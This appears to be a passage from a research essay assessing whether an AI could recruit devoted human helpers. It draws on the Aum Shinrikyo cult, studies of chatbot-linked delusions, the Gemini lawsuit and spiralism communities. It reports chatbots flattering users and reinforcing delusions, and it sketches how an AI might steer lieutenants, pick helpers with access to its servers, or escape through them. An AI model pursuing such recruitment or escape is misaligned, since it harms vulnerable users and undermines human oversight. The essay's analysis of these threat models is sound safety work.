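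Shoko Asahara, a partially blind man from a poor family, founded a yoga and meditation group in Tokyo in 1984 with 15 followers. The group took the name Aum Shinrikyo in 1987. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* puts its membership at about 4,000 in 1989 and 10,000 in Japan by 1995. It had its own publishing company, about two dozen properties in Japan, and offices in Russia, Germany and the United States. Fair Observer describes the recruits as largely young, well-educated idealists, many with professional careers. They included doctors and people with scientific training.

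Asahara at first taught that enough enlightened people could save the world from catastrophe. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline* recounts how the movement gradually turned to violence. In 1988 a member died during harsh religious exercises, and the leaders hid the death to protect the movement's reputation. A man who had helped with the cover-up lost faith and wanted to expose it, and other members killed him on Asahara's orders in early 1989. That November, members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented people opposed to Aum, together with his wife and infant son.

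Asahara justified such killings with a doctrine that a spiritually advanced person could help a victim's soul by killing them. Tomomasa Nakagawa, a qualified doctor, later said he had felt elated when Asahara chose him for the attack on Sakamoto because he took it as recognition of his spiritual progress. He still had his medical training and could still follow instructions, but his view of when killing was right had changed.

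The killers did not confess to the Sakamoto murders until the summer of 1995, almost six years afterwards. Their silence is strong evidence of discretion, but belief was not the only reason people kept quiet. Anyone who had taken part could go to prison, and each crime made leaving more dangerous. Aum also killed dissidents and kidnapped members who tried to flee. The police also helped Aum by investigating it so slackly.

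In 1990 Aum spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election, and all its candidates lost. Asahara blamed a conspiracy and soon announced that universal salvation was no longer possible. The movement then set up secret laboratories to make biological and chemical weapons.

In June 1994 Aum members released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto. The World Religions and Spirituality Project counts seven deaths and more than 500 injuries, while Fox News gives eight deaths. On 20 March 1995 members attacked the Tokyo subway. Early figures, such as those in Tricycle, were 11 dead and 5,500 injured, but by 2011 the usual count was 13 dead and 6,252 injured. Asahara had learned that the police were about to search Aum's premises, and he probably ordered the attack to create enough confusion to prevent the search. If so, the attack failed, because the police began their raids two days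 later.

### A small core and thousands of other members

Bleek writes that roughly a dozen members of Asahara's inner circle personally carried out Aum's assassinations and attacks. That is about one in 800 of the Japanese membership in 1995. Courts later convicted more than 100 people of crimes connected with Aum, still only about 1 percent of the membership. Ordinary members helped in other ways, probably often without knowing what their work was for.

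| Component | Inner circle | Ordinary members |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness | Killed when Asahara told them to | Worked for the movement, but few knew of the crimes |
| Ability | Professional and scientific training, not always in the right field | Enough to run communes and staff facilities |
| Steadiness | Kept trying through years of failure | Some fled, and most left after the Tokyo attack |
| Discretion | Hid several murders for years | Had little to reveal |
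| Access | The movement's money, land and buildings | Mainly their own labour |

The ordinary members are as relevant to an AI as the killers. A few people who knew a project's purpose could use the labour of many who did not know it and needed only to trust the movement. This also meant fewer people could expose the project.

Between 80 and 90 percent of Aum's members left after the Tokyo attack, and some senior figures, including Ikuo Hayashi, one of the subway attackers, began to confess within a few months. Others kept the movement going under a new name, apologised for its crimes and renounced violence. Members who had accepted Aum's teachings for years often could not stay once they knew what it had done. An AI that depended on deceived followers would also risk losing them when they learned the truth.

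### Why one weapons programme killed people and the other failed

The most detailed evidence on Aum as an organisation comes from Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank. They interviewed and corresponded with former Aum leaders, some of them in prison. Wittes (2011) reproduces the study's main findings in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*.

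Aum's chemical programme killed people, and Danzig and colleagues concluded that it was more capable than the Tokyo attack alone would suggest. The biological programme did not cause the mass casualties Aum wanted, despite years of work and a willingness to spend millions of dollars on its weapons. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, also stresses that it failed despite dedicated staff, high motivation and impressive resources.

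Both programmes belonged to the same movement, served the same leader and drew on the same funds, and there is no sign that the people in one believed less firmly than those in the other. Their devotion therefore can't explain why only one succeeded. The biological work was harder, and the man in charge of it had trained in a related field that did not prepare him well. He lacked practical experience, which conviction could not give him even if it kept him working.

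Devotion made Aum's members persistent. Danzig and colleagues found that accidents and repeated failures did not stop them, and warned that a group's early failures may precede a success. Such persistence is an advantage in a helper, because a paid worker might have given up much earlier. But it is only useful if people learn from their mistakes, and Aum's way of working often prevented that.

### How devotion made Aum less competent

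Part of the problem was that Aum's leaders, many of them early disciples of Asahara, handled the key work on both programmes. Danzig and colleagues found that this hierarchy gave power and resources to some people who were poorly placed to make good judgements about the weapons. They do not claim that Asahara awarded technical posts for loyalty. But a leader who chooses among people he trusts will sometimes pass over the person who knows most if that trust depends on years of devotion.

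Secrecy further narrowed Aum's choice of people. Keeping the work within the leadership made discovery less likely but left the leaders with few skills besides their own. Aum couldn't advertise for a specialist or hire a consultant, as a company could, without telling someone what the work was for, and a specialist who was merely sympathetic to its religion might have gone to the police. Any AI that needed skilled people for a secret crime would face the same trade-off between discretion and ability.

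Asahara also received unreliable information. Senior members often exaggerated the progress of their favourite projects to win his approval, according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). A disciple who reported a failure risked losing the favour of the man he believed to be the source of his salvation. Reporting success was likely to bring him more money, and Asahara then spent more on failing projects because the people running them had told him they were going well. Members also knew that Aum had killed some of those who turned against it, which probably made them less willing to speak frankly.

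Asahara's impulses caused further damage. *Syncretism in Japanese New Religions* observes that members left doctrine to him, and they seem to have been similarly reluctant to overrule him on practical matters. Bleek finds no particular outside event that explains why Aum resumed its biological work in 1992, and attributes the decision to Asahara's whims. The movement also took an interest in earthquake machines and in space mirrors several miles wide. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts*, name unchecked fantasy, ideological restrictions and capricious leadership as the main obstacles to its engineering.

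Suspicion also interrupted Aum's weapons work. In 1990 the police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The others concluded that a raid was coming and dismantled their weapons facilities, which the police did not know existed. Their caution was reasonable, since a raid would have been disastrous, but they lost a great deal of work.

These problems also occur in ordinary companies, where managers promote loyal colleagues and employees hide bad news from an intimidating boss. Obedience had advantages too, because Asahara could start an expensive project without persuading a board or answering to shareholders. Given Aum's history, devotion plausibly worsened its mistakes, but there is no otherwise similar group of less devoted people to compare it with.

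The interviews also have limits. The prisoners were describing events from well over a decade earlier, and some were awaiting execution. They had reason to emphasise Asahara's control and perhaps to make their own part look clumsy. Danzig and colleagues acknowledge many gaps and uncertainties. The failure of the biological programme is more certain than any one prisoner's story, because the evidence for it doesn't come only from the prisoners' memories.

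### Were Applewhite and Asahara mentally ill?

Applewhite thought he was a prophet from the Bible and a being from another world, and Asahara said that the god Shiva had given him a mission to save humanity. Both claims were grandiose and about the men themselves, two features that Pierre advises looking for as signs of delusion. But Applewhite shared his claim with Nettles from the start, and religious founders often say that a god has chosen them.

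Lalich writes that Applewhite was in a psychological crisis when he first met Nettles, but that does not establish a diagnosis, and accounts of the meeting, in a Houston hospital, differ. He led the group for more than two decades and had a book of procedures updated every day. This is hard to reconcile with severe disorganisation, though a person with delusional disorder might manage it. Towards the end he told some followers that he was dying, and he was rumoured to believe he had cancer. He did have severe heart disease, so his belief that he had little time left was not obviously a delusion, even if he was wrong about the cause.

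Opinions about Asahara range from a delusional madman to a swindler who wanted money and power. The World Religions and Spirituality Project describes him as increasingly paranoid from about 1989. He claimed that the Japanese and American governments were attacking Aum, and that someone had sprayed its commune with sarin. After the biological attacks failed, he decided that American officials had exaggerated the danger of such weapons to mislead groups like his. But some of his fears had a basis in fact. Journalists and lawyers were investigating Aum, its members had committed murders, and the police eventually came. Some of what looks like psychosis may have been ordinary fear that his crimes would be discovered.

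The timing of the Tokyo attack also fits more than one interpretation. Asahara may have meant to delay a police search, which is an understandable purpose even though his method was cruel and badly judged. He may also have believed that a cosmic war had begun. At his trial he said his disciples had committed the crimes without him, which could have been a delusion or a calculated lie. The court convicted him and sentenced him to death in 2004, but as with Breivik, the verdict doesn't settle the medical question.

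Even if both men were psychotic, their groups would not have been made up of psychotic people. A movement can divide the work much as the two people in a *folie à deux* do, with the leader supplying the mission and healthy followers running the business, keeping the accounts and arranging transport. The leader's illness may then show mainly in the group's aims and hardly at all in its daily life. This could explain how Aum managed its property and money competently while some of its leaders looked for ways to cause earthquakes.

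The reverse arrangement, a sensible leader with mostly psychotic followers, would work much less well because each deluded follower would be difficult to steer. Calling an entire movement "mad" because its founder was ill hides the difference between a deluded leader and deluded followers, and may lead an observer to expect incompetence from followers who are able to carry out their orders.

### What the two groups show about an AI's helpers

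People remember Heaven's Gate and Aum because of what they did. Reader (2012) writes in *Globally Aum* that for security services and policymakers, Aum remains the "public face" of chemical and biological terrorism. Movements whose members quarrelled, lost interest or went home rarely attract such attention. The two cases show that functioning people can act together on extraordinary beliefs, but we can't estimate from them how often this happens, because the two groups could be 10% of 20 comparable movements or 0.1% of 2,000.

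Both groups also had human leaders who spent years among their followers. An AI could send instructions at any hour and demand a report every twelve minutes, but it could not share a house with its followers or physically stop someone from leaving. Aum's leaders beat members and brought back those who had fled, which required people to be there in person.

Heaven's Gate offers some evidence that devotion can survive a leader's physical absence, at least among people who already believe. In the early years, most members usually didn't know where Applewhite and Nettles were. Some drifted away during this time, while those who stayed became more dependent on the pair. Followers also remained loyal to Nettles for 12 years after her death, and Applewhite lectured beside an empty chair that represented her. But these followers had met Nettles, and Applewhite was there to speak for her, so their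 loyalty doesn't show that a voice on a screen could have attracted them or held the group together by itself.

An AI might solve the problem by appointing human lieutenants to enforce rules, share meals with members and notice when one was having doubts. The lieutenants would also gain power over the followers, and might use it for their own aims. If they revered the AI as Aum's senior members revered Asahara, they would have the same reason to exaggerate their progress. The AI might catch some false reports by checking photographs, bank records or sensor readings. Otherwise it would depend on its followers' honesty, and the most devoted might be the least willing to disappoint it with bad news.

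## People who became deluded while using chatbots

Applewhite and Asahara lived among their followers and gave them real work, but chatbots have drawn people into false beliefs without doing either. These cases are the most direct evidence of what happens when an AI supports someone's delusion, though almost nothing these people did could have helped the AI. Most of the cases came to light because the person suffered harm, so we can learn little from them about users who stayed well.

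### How a delusional spiral develops

A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which a chatbot and a user reinforce the user's false beliefs. In the simplest account, a user mentions an unusual idea and the chatbot agrees, perhaps calling it important. The user becomes more certain and returns with a bolder version, which the chatbot also accepts. The process resembles *folie à deux*, a delusion shared by two people, except that one party is a program available at any hour.

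A sceptic could argue that these users might have become deluded whatever the chatbot wrote, since people who are becoming ill have long built delusions around radio and television. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) compared this explanation with the view that the chatbot contributed, using about 390,000 messages from the conversations of 19 people who had become deluded while using chatbots. A language model labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion, and the researchers calculated how well earlier messages predicted later ones.

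In their model, every delusional message makes later ones more likely, but its influence fades. If *p* is the probability that a speaker's next message endorses a delusion, then

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* + Σ *β*ₘ*z*ₘ.

Here *α* is the speaker's baseline tendency. The sum covers two pathways, one from the speaker's own earlier messages and one from the other party's. For each pathway, *z*ₘ is the accumulated influence of past delusional messages and *β*ₘ is its weight. The influence of each message halves after a fixed number of the speaker's turns.

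| Pathway | Weight (*β*) | Half-life in turns | Average effect on the odds of a delusional message |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 1.3 times |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 1.5 times |
| User to the same user's later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 1.5 times |
| Chatbot to its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 3.0 times |

A user's delusional message strongly affects the chatbot's next reply, but the effect fades almost immediately. The chatbot's earlier delusional messages have a weaker effect on its replies that lasts longer. For example, a chatbot that has called a theory a breakthrough tends to keep calling it one. Because the chatbot sends new delusional messages before the effect of its old ones has faded, this effect builds up until it outweighs the other influences.

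The model fitted the messages far better when it included chatbots' influence on users. This is evidence against the sceptic's explanation, but it doesn't prove that the chatbots caused the delusions. A week without sleep, for example, could make a user's messages more delusional without appearing in the transcript. An experiment would be more convincing, but it would be unethical to try to make volunteers deluded. The labels were also imperfect. For about a third of the user messages that the software marked as delusional, most human raters would have disagreed.

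Mehta and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could turn a harmless odd belief into a clinical problem by keeping the person preoccupied with it. Peters and her colleagues found that preoccupation and distress distinguished patients from Druids and Hare Krishnas.

Scott Alexander's *In Search Of AI Psychosis* describes another loop, which can continue without the chatbot once it has begun. Someone who believes they have a cosmic mission becomes excited and stops sleeping, and the lost sleep produces more delusions and excitement. This can end in full mania in people prone to it, even if the chatbot only flattered them.

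### What the 19 users did

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) describe the same 19 users' conversations in more detail in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. Where the researchers could identify the chatbot, it was usually GPT-4o. More than 70 percent of chatbot messages contained flattery or uncritical agreement, and 37.5 percent attributed grand importance to the user or the user's ideas. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient. Moore and colleagues write in one place that all 19 also expressed romantic interest in the chatbot, and in another that 15 did.

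After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued on average more than twice as long as it did after other messages. One user and chatbot exchanged about 121,000 messages over 583 days, or roughly 200 a day. The user was remarkably steady, but all of that effort went into the conversation, and someone who writes a hundred messages a day to a chatbot has little time left to do anything on its behalf.

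The users did much less outside the conversations. Several wrote mystical texts or tested powers they thought they had, and one planned a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. One decided to tell space agencies about a way of seeing into the future, and another tried to found a church. Another came to believe that AI was sentient, that OpenAI was committing genocide, and that its employees therefore had to die. This user later died by suicide.

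Some users tried to protect the chatbot because they feared that "their" version would disappear. One repeatedly pasted a passage of text into new conversations to bring its personality back. This is the closest anyone in the transcripts came to working for an AI. Pasting the text took no particular skill, access or secrecy, and it preserved only a style of conversation, since the company still controlled the model.

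Threats against developers could do far more damage, but they would not obviously help an AI either. They bring in the police and give companies a reason to tighten their safeguards, which would hurt an AI that wanted to avoid attention. Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages, and the chatbots discouraged violence after only about 17 percent of them. Moore and colleagues give two figures for how often the chatbots encouraged it, 17 percent and 33 percent.

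### How often it happens

The available estimates measure different things. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the company's work on warning signs in users' messages. Irina Raicu, an internet ethicist at Santa Clara University, quotes OpenAI's estimate of how many users show "possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania". In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used software to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Alexander asked his blog's readers about people they knew.

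| Source | What was counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Weekly ChatGPT users showing possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
| OpenAI | Messages showing such signs | 0.01% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Claude conversations with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Claude conversations in which the user seems to have taken on a distorted view | 0.048% |
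| Alexander, loose definition | People whose friends, family or colleagues noticed signs of AI psychosis | About 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Alexander, strict definition | The same, but only people who became fully psychotic with no known history or risk factor | About 1 in 100,000 a year |

The Decoder calculates that OpenAI's rate of 0.07 percent comes to about 560,000 of the roughly 800 million people who use ChatGPT each week. OpenAI cautions that its numbers are rough. Any report that gives the rate as 0.7 percent has misplaced the decimal point, an error that would raise the total to 5.6 million.

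OpenAI's weekly figure of 560,000 people doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT made ill, because it may include people who would have had a psychotic or manic episode anyway and wrote to ChatGPT during it. The same person can also show signs in many weeks, so multiplying the figure by 52 wouldn't give a yearly total. Both points help explain why OpenAI's rate for one week is about seven times Alexander's loose estimate for a year. Friends may also miss signs that appear in someone's private messages.

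In the Claude study, a "severe" rating meant that the chatbot had confirmed a delusional belief or supplied fabricated information, so the rate of 0.076 percent, about 1,140 conversations, includes some in which the user was not deluded. The lower rate of 0.048 percent, about 720 conversations, is based on signs that a user had adopted a false view, such as acting on it. Sharma and colleagues consider it a minimum, because people may act on a belief later without telling the chatbot. More than 95 percent of the software's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and a "moderate" case rated "severe" would count as a success by this measure.

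The Claude study also describes users who seemed obedient rather than deluded. Some called the chatbot "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions, though some of this may have been role play. Others asked it to write their romantic messages and apparently sent them word for word. Such extreme deference was rare. These people might be easier to steer than someone with a private delusion, and nothing in the descriptions suggests they couldn't hold a job.

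Alexander's estimate depends on several assumptions. His 4,156 respondents agreed to take the survey without knowing its subject. He assumed that each was close to about 150 people, or 623,400 in total, and the respondents reported 77 cases among them. To check the method, he also asked how many people close to them had an identical twin or were called Michael, and the answers matched the known rates well. But respondents can know a friend's name much more easily than they can judge whether the friend is psychotic.

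The survey is more useful for what it shows about the mix of cases. Among the 60 that Alexander could classify:

- 19 people already had a psychotic illness.
- 19 had other risk factors, such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories.
- 16 had no known risk factors and picked up odd ideas but stayed mostly normal.
- 6 had no known risk factors and became fully psychotic.

So more than a quarter of these people had a strange new belief but still lived largely ordinary lives. They resemble the memetic cocoon's capable believers more than anyone in the transcripts does, although the survey had no question about whether they would act on a chatbot's behalf.

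It is unclear whether such cases are becoming more common. Sharma and colleagues studied conversations on which Claude users had left feedback and found that moderate or severe ratings became more frequent between late 2024 and late 2025. They couldn't tell whether the chatbot, its users or which conversations users left feedback on had changed. OpenAI reported that an update to ChatGPT had reduced unsuitable responses in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 percent. Both claims could be true, since they concern different products and measures.

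### What 185 people reported

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, September 2026) analyzed 185 reports of harm that people sent to the Human Line Project, a support group, between August 2025 and February 2026. About half of these people wrote about themselves, and the rest wrote about a relative, partner or friend. Clinicians judged that 102 of the reports described delusions, most often grandiose ones. The most common theme was that the AI was conscious.

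| Reported outcome | People writing about themselves (95) | People writing about someone else (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Job loss | 13.7% | 20.0% |
| Hospital admission | 20.0% | 22.2% |

The two groups differ most on isolation and loss of insight (no longer recognising that something is wrong), and much less on hospital admission and job loss, which are easier to establish. People who lack insight can hardly report it, and relatives may write mainly about the worst cases. The form for relatives also asked directly about isolation.

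Overall, at least one person in six lost a job and one in five went into hospital. Others may also have lost jobs. Morrin and colleagues warn that an outcome may have occurred even if a report doesn't mention it, and only 53 of the reports made clear whether the person had a job to begin with.

Symptoms lasted a median of four months in the 84 reports that gave a length. The final median would be longer, since 30 people still had symptoms when their reports were written. The data-centre engineer in the earlier example, who had to work in secret for a year, would have had trouble keeping an episode like this unnoticed. Only eight reports mentioned recovery, but relatives who send a report during a crisis can't yet know how it will end. Harm to others appeared in five reports and arrest in nine.

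The chatbot's role in these cases is also uncertain. More than half of the people who wrote about themselves already had a psychiatric diagnosis, though only 8 percent had been diagnosed with a psychotic disorder. Nobody checked the reports against medical records, and the clinicians agreed only moderately on whether a report described a delusion (kappa 0.52). Most of the harms with a known date began between April and September 2025. GPT-4o became unusually flattering that April, but press coverage grew then too and may have led more people to link their harm to a chatbot.

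The Human Line Project also supplied some of the transcripts for the Stanford study, so the same people may appear in both. Moore and colleagues cite a separate source, a review of psychiatrists' notes in which Olsen and colleagues found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. Those patients were already in psychiatric care, so their records can't be used to judge how well other users were managing.

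### Five individual cases

Five cases show in more detail what such people did and how long they could keep going. As far as anyone knows, nobody else shared their central beliefs, so all five belong in the "nobody else shares the belief" row of the earlier grid. The five people differed much more in how well they functioned.

| Person | What happened | Benefit to the chatbot | Ability to act |
|---|---|---|---|
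| Allan Brooks | Pursued a supposed discovery, then checked it | None | Kept working on it, and recovered |
| Christian Faith Madison | Lost her job and went into hospital | None evident | Lost at least for a time |
| Jaswant Singh Chail | Planned and attempted an attack at Windsor Castle | None | Enough to prepare and travel |
| Stein-Erik Soelberg | Killed his mother | None | Not clear |
| Jonathan Gavalas | Went armed to an airport area, according to a lawsuit | None outside an imagined story | A few days, according to the lawsuit |

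Brooks was convinced he had made an important mathematical discovery. He stopped believing this partly because he asked a second chatbot, which correctly described the first one's claims as baseless. According to the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, New York Times journalists later found that the second chatbot could also end up making similar claims. Brooks then helped Moore and colleagues find participants for their study.

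Brooks changed his mind when he met contrary evidence, so it is doubtful that he had a delusion as DSM-5-TR defines it. He may have been a capable person with bad information. That would have made him more useful to an AI than most people in this section, but also riskier, because capable people whom an AI deceives may check its claims with someone else.

Madison's case is closer to the typical report of harm. She lost her job and any access that came with it, and someone in hospital can do very little for a chatbot.

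Chail, who planned to kill the Queen, was arrested in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. He had confided in a companion chatbot, which would not have benefited from her death. He was able to prepare the attack but could not keep quiet about it.

Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, in 2025. Her heirs are suing OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her, according to O'Brien (2026), in *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old*. Even if the allegation is true, the system gained nothing from the killing.

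### The Gemini lawsuit

Jonathan Gavalas's case comes closest to an AI sending a person on a mission, but the account rests largely on a lawsuit his father filed against Google in March 2026. O'Brien reports that Gavalas, who was 36 and going through a divorce, used a voice version of Google's chatbot Gemini and came to treat it as his wife. The complaint says he believed it was conscious and trapped in a warehouse near Miami's airport. In late September 2025 he allegedly went there with knives and tactical gear to look for a humanoid robot and intercept a truck, which never came. He killed himself a few days later.

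According to the Miami Herald, the complaint alleges that Gemini convinced Gavalas he had been chosen to lead a war to "free" it. ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man’s death by suicide and ‘mass casualty' attempt* also reports an allegation that Gemini persuaded him his father was a foreign intelligence asset. Google says Gemini told Gavalas it was an AI and referred him to a crisis line many times, and that Gemini is designed not to encourage violence or self-harm.

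If the allegations are true, they weaken the argument that deluded people are nearly impossible to steer. A doctor or friend who gives an instruction has to fit it into a delusion the patient already has. According to the complaint, Gemini helped create Gavalas's delusion, and its instructions were part of the same story. He was allegedly willing to travel, carry weapons and risk his life for it.

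But the mission could not have helped Gemini, which runs on Google's computers, not in a warehouse. A system trying to escape would have needed someone with access to those computers, and Gavalas worked with his father in a debt relief business. The alleged orders also made him less useful, because the story set him against his father, a colleague who might have helped him stay well. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* reports that he had used the chatbot for two months and that the suit describes the end as a "four-day descent". Someone who could help for only four days might manage a simple errand, such as collecting a parcel, but not a year of secret work.

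### The lack of a strategy

In August 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares observed that chatbots showed no strategy, only what the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement calls "local behaviors" that push users towards delusion. Later evidence mostly supports this. In the Stanford transcripts, the strongest influence on a chatbot's delusional messages was its own earlier messages. The chatbots seem to have been continuing a pattern already set in the conversation, which doesn't require a hidden aim.

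A system trying to recruit helpers would have reason to look for users with valuable access and give them tasks that changed something outside the conversation. It would also benefit if they slept, kept their jobs and said nothing odd to their colleagues. The chatbots in these cases instead agreed with whoever was talking to them. Many of the users became isolated, and some lost the jobs or relationships that might have made them useful to such a system.

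The Gavalas allegations include orders, so they are a partial exception. But a chatbot that continues a thriller with the user as the hero will produce missions, villains and deadlines because such stories contain them. This explains the alleged mission better than the idea that the chatbot was trying to gain something.

The known cases involved no strategy, but they are limited evidence about deliberate recruitment. A system that chose its helpers well and kept them healthy would leave few traces, since neither side would have reason to publish the conversation. The known cases also come mainly from systems of 2025 or earlier, which may have been unable to plan over months. And because these delusions seem to have been a by-product of flattery and consistency, they don't show what kind of person deliberate recruitment would produce.

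### People who never reach a court or clinic

Each source selects for harm in some way. The Stanford participants came forward because they felt harmed, and the researchers left out transcripts without signs of delusion. The Human Line Project asked for reports of harm. Lawsuits usually require an injury or a death, and a psychiatrist's notes cover only people who became patients. Someone who believes a chatbot is a trapped god but still goes to work, pays the bills and keeps quiet about it is unlikely to appear in any of these sources.

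Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 users develop a grandiose belief with a chatbot's support and 100 of them lose their jobs. If half of those 100 report what happened, but only 2 percent of the other 900 do, researchers will receive 68 reports. About 74 percent of the reports will describe job loss, although the true rate is 10 percent.

Collections of chatbot cases leave out people who coped, so they make believers look less capable than they are. Anyone who uses these cases to argue that an AI's followers would be helpless is relying on that omission. Databases of lone attackers have the opposite bias.

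Alexander's survey avoids some of the bias because it included friends and relatives who had not sought help as well as those who had. He also describes a member of his family who is happily married, ran a successful business, and has a private theory of evolution based on quantum mechanics. This man did not get the theory from a chatbot, but one seems to have helped him return to it. He mentions it only when someone else raises the subject. Alexander thinks there must be millions of such people, and most of them would not appear even in a survey like his, which counts only people whose friends have noticed a change.

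## Organised belief and attachment centred on AI systems

People with odd beliefs about AI who never reach a court or clinic may still post on online forums. Some users have gathered there around mystical ideas about chatbots, and others have campaigned to keep GPT-4o. These groups are closer to a devoted, functioning following than the individual cases are, though so far their members have mostly posted messages and lobbied OpenAI.

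### People who post on behalf of a chatbot

In 2025 the software engineer Adele Lopez searched hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts to find out what chatbots were doing with users who had become psychotic. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025), she reports that psychosis was a small part of what she found. Many more people were posting on behalf of a chatbot persona that they believed had "awakened". These personas wrote about spirals so often that Lopez called them Spiral Personas, and the press now calls the belief system spiralism.

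In a typical case, a user reported in April 2025 that ChatGPT had awakened. A few weeks later the user introduced the persona on Reddit with a long statement written by the chatbot. By June the pair, who called themselves a "dyad", had often begun a project, such as a website, a manifesto or an appeal for AI rights. Many also shared "seeds", short texts meant to make a similar character appear in other people's chatbots. By July some accounts posted almost nothing written by a human. Lopez stresses that the timing and order varied a great deal.

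Members generally believe the AI is conscious. The spiral stands for awareness, growth and unity among AIs, but its meaning is vague. Lopez was unsure whether members share a doctrine or only a set of themes. Rolling Stone's *This Spiral-Obsessed AI 'Cult' Spreads Mystical Delusions Through Chatbots* quotes a man called David who has met "companions" on nearly every AI model and considers them "sovereign beings". Others give themselves titles such as Flamekeeper or Mirrorwalker. Lopez thinks most members take these ideas at least somewhat seriously and feel hopeful and special because they are present at the start of a new era.

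Their work suits simple tasks better than secret ones. In one case, two chatbots exchanged encoded messages through their users, who probably weren't reading them. Lopez decoded the messages and found, among other things, commitments to non-violence. Relaying such messages is a little like the parcel errand, since it takes little skill and the helper need not know the contents. But these people mostly publish, and moderators of other forums quickly remove their posts as spam. Some personas also wrote plans for replacing present-day civilisation, which Lopez found silly and unrealistic.

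### How many people, and how many are ill

Lopez recorded 115 cases on Reddit and had seen many more she had not yet recorded. When readers asked for a total, she guessed between about 2,000 and tens of thousands. She had searched only about half the communities in one directory, and knew of similar groups on X, Facebook, Discord and LinkedIn. Her estimate is therefore an informed impression, and she admits she is not very organised about collecting data.

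One reader argued that the true number could exceed a million, because most people post little or nothing online, so a search of public posts would miss them. The reader accepted that a few thousand was more likely if the personas prompted people to post. Lopez then estimated that perhaps 30 percent of the accounts were new. Their owners seem to have joined Reddit to post about their chatbots, which fits the lower figure. The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into* describes the movement as niche.

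Lopez considers psychosis the exception among these users. The strongest predictors she noticed were heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, an interest in mysticism, and a history of mental illness, neurodivergence or brain injury. She also found successful software developers, AI enthusiasts and people who had once sneered at them. But she read posts without examining anyone, and a Reddit account doesn't show whether its owner has a job or sleeps at night. One commenter on her essay described an episode from April to late June with boundless energy, little need for sleep and grandiose ideas. Another reader recognised this as mania, and the commenter largely agreed.

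An earlier version of the essay claimed that most of the personas reinforced users' "delusional beliefs". Readers objected that this implied most of the users were delusional, and Lopez changed the wording to "false beliefs". The correction matters because healthy people can hold false beliefs about a chatbot, and the posts alone could not show anything more than false belief.

Another critic complained that the essay examined the chatbots' texts closely but hardly asked what the users believed. The critic compared this to describing Christianity as an infectious text that makes people build large halls and read aloud in them. A person who thinks a conscious being is in distress has an ordinary reason to post on its behalf, so "misguided altruism" might describe the behaviour better than parasitism. Lopez agreed that altruism and curiosity explain much of the behaviour, but thought an inflated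 sense of importance also drives people. She added that a relationship can be parasitic even if the human consents.

The critic's explanation is more useful for judging potential helpers. Someone who acts out of altruism may work hard and follow requests sensibly, but may stop on learning that there is nobody to help. Lopez reports that users often recovered after the chatbot told them a lie that was too blatant. A deluded person would be more likely to explain the lie away.

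It is also unclear whether the personas spread anything like a plan. Lopez thinks the pattern most likely perpetuates itself without malicious intent, as biological parasites do. One reader compared the seeds to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold. In that case the seed would only trigger a tendency already present in the model, and very little information would pass from one chatbot to the next. A recruiter could not rely on this to deliver instructions. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up essay, notes that the parasite comparison had so far been mostly descriptive and considers what it would predict.

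### What can be said about Robotheism

Robotheism, which The Link described as the belief in a god inside the chatbot, is close to spiralism but more openly religious. It is also harder to assess, because the newspaper's description does not establish how many people belong or what they do together. Nor does it establish whether any of them is ill, since its remark about "AI psychosis" is not a diagnosis.

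KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, has covered people who claim spiritual awakenings through chatbots. A self-proclaimed prophet with no followers is not an example of organised belief, because he is one person with a private belief, however many messages he exchanges with a chatbot.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

The campaign for GPT-4o involved no religion and achieved more. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) traces the dispute from the model's first removal. The last date in the table comes from *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, an OpenAI help page.

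| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | Released GPT-4o |
| 7 August 2025 | Launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT |
| A few days later | Restored it for paying subscribers after protests |
| 29 January 2026 | Announced its retirement |
| 13 February 2026 | Retired it from ordinary use in ChatGPT |
| 17 February 2026 | Withdrew the version that developers could use to get ChatGPT's latest GPT-4o |
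| 3 April 2026 | Ended the remaining access for business and education customers |

An older, fixed version of GPT-4o was still available to developers when Wu was writing in August 2026.

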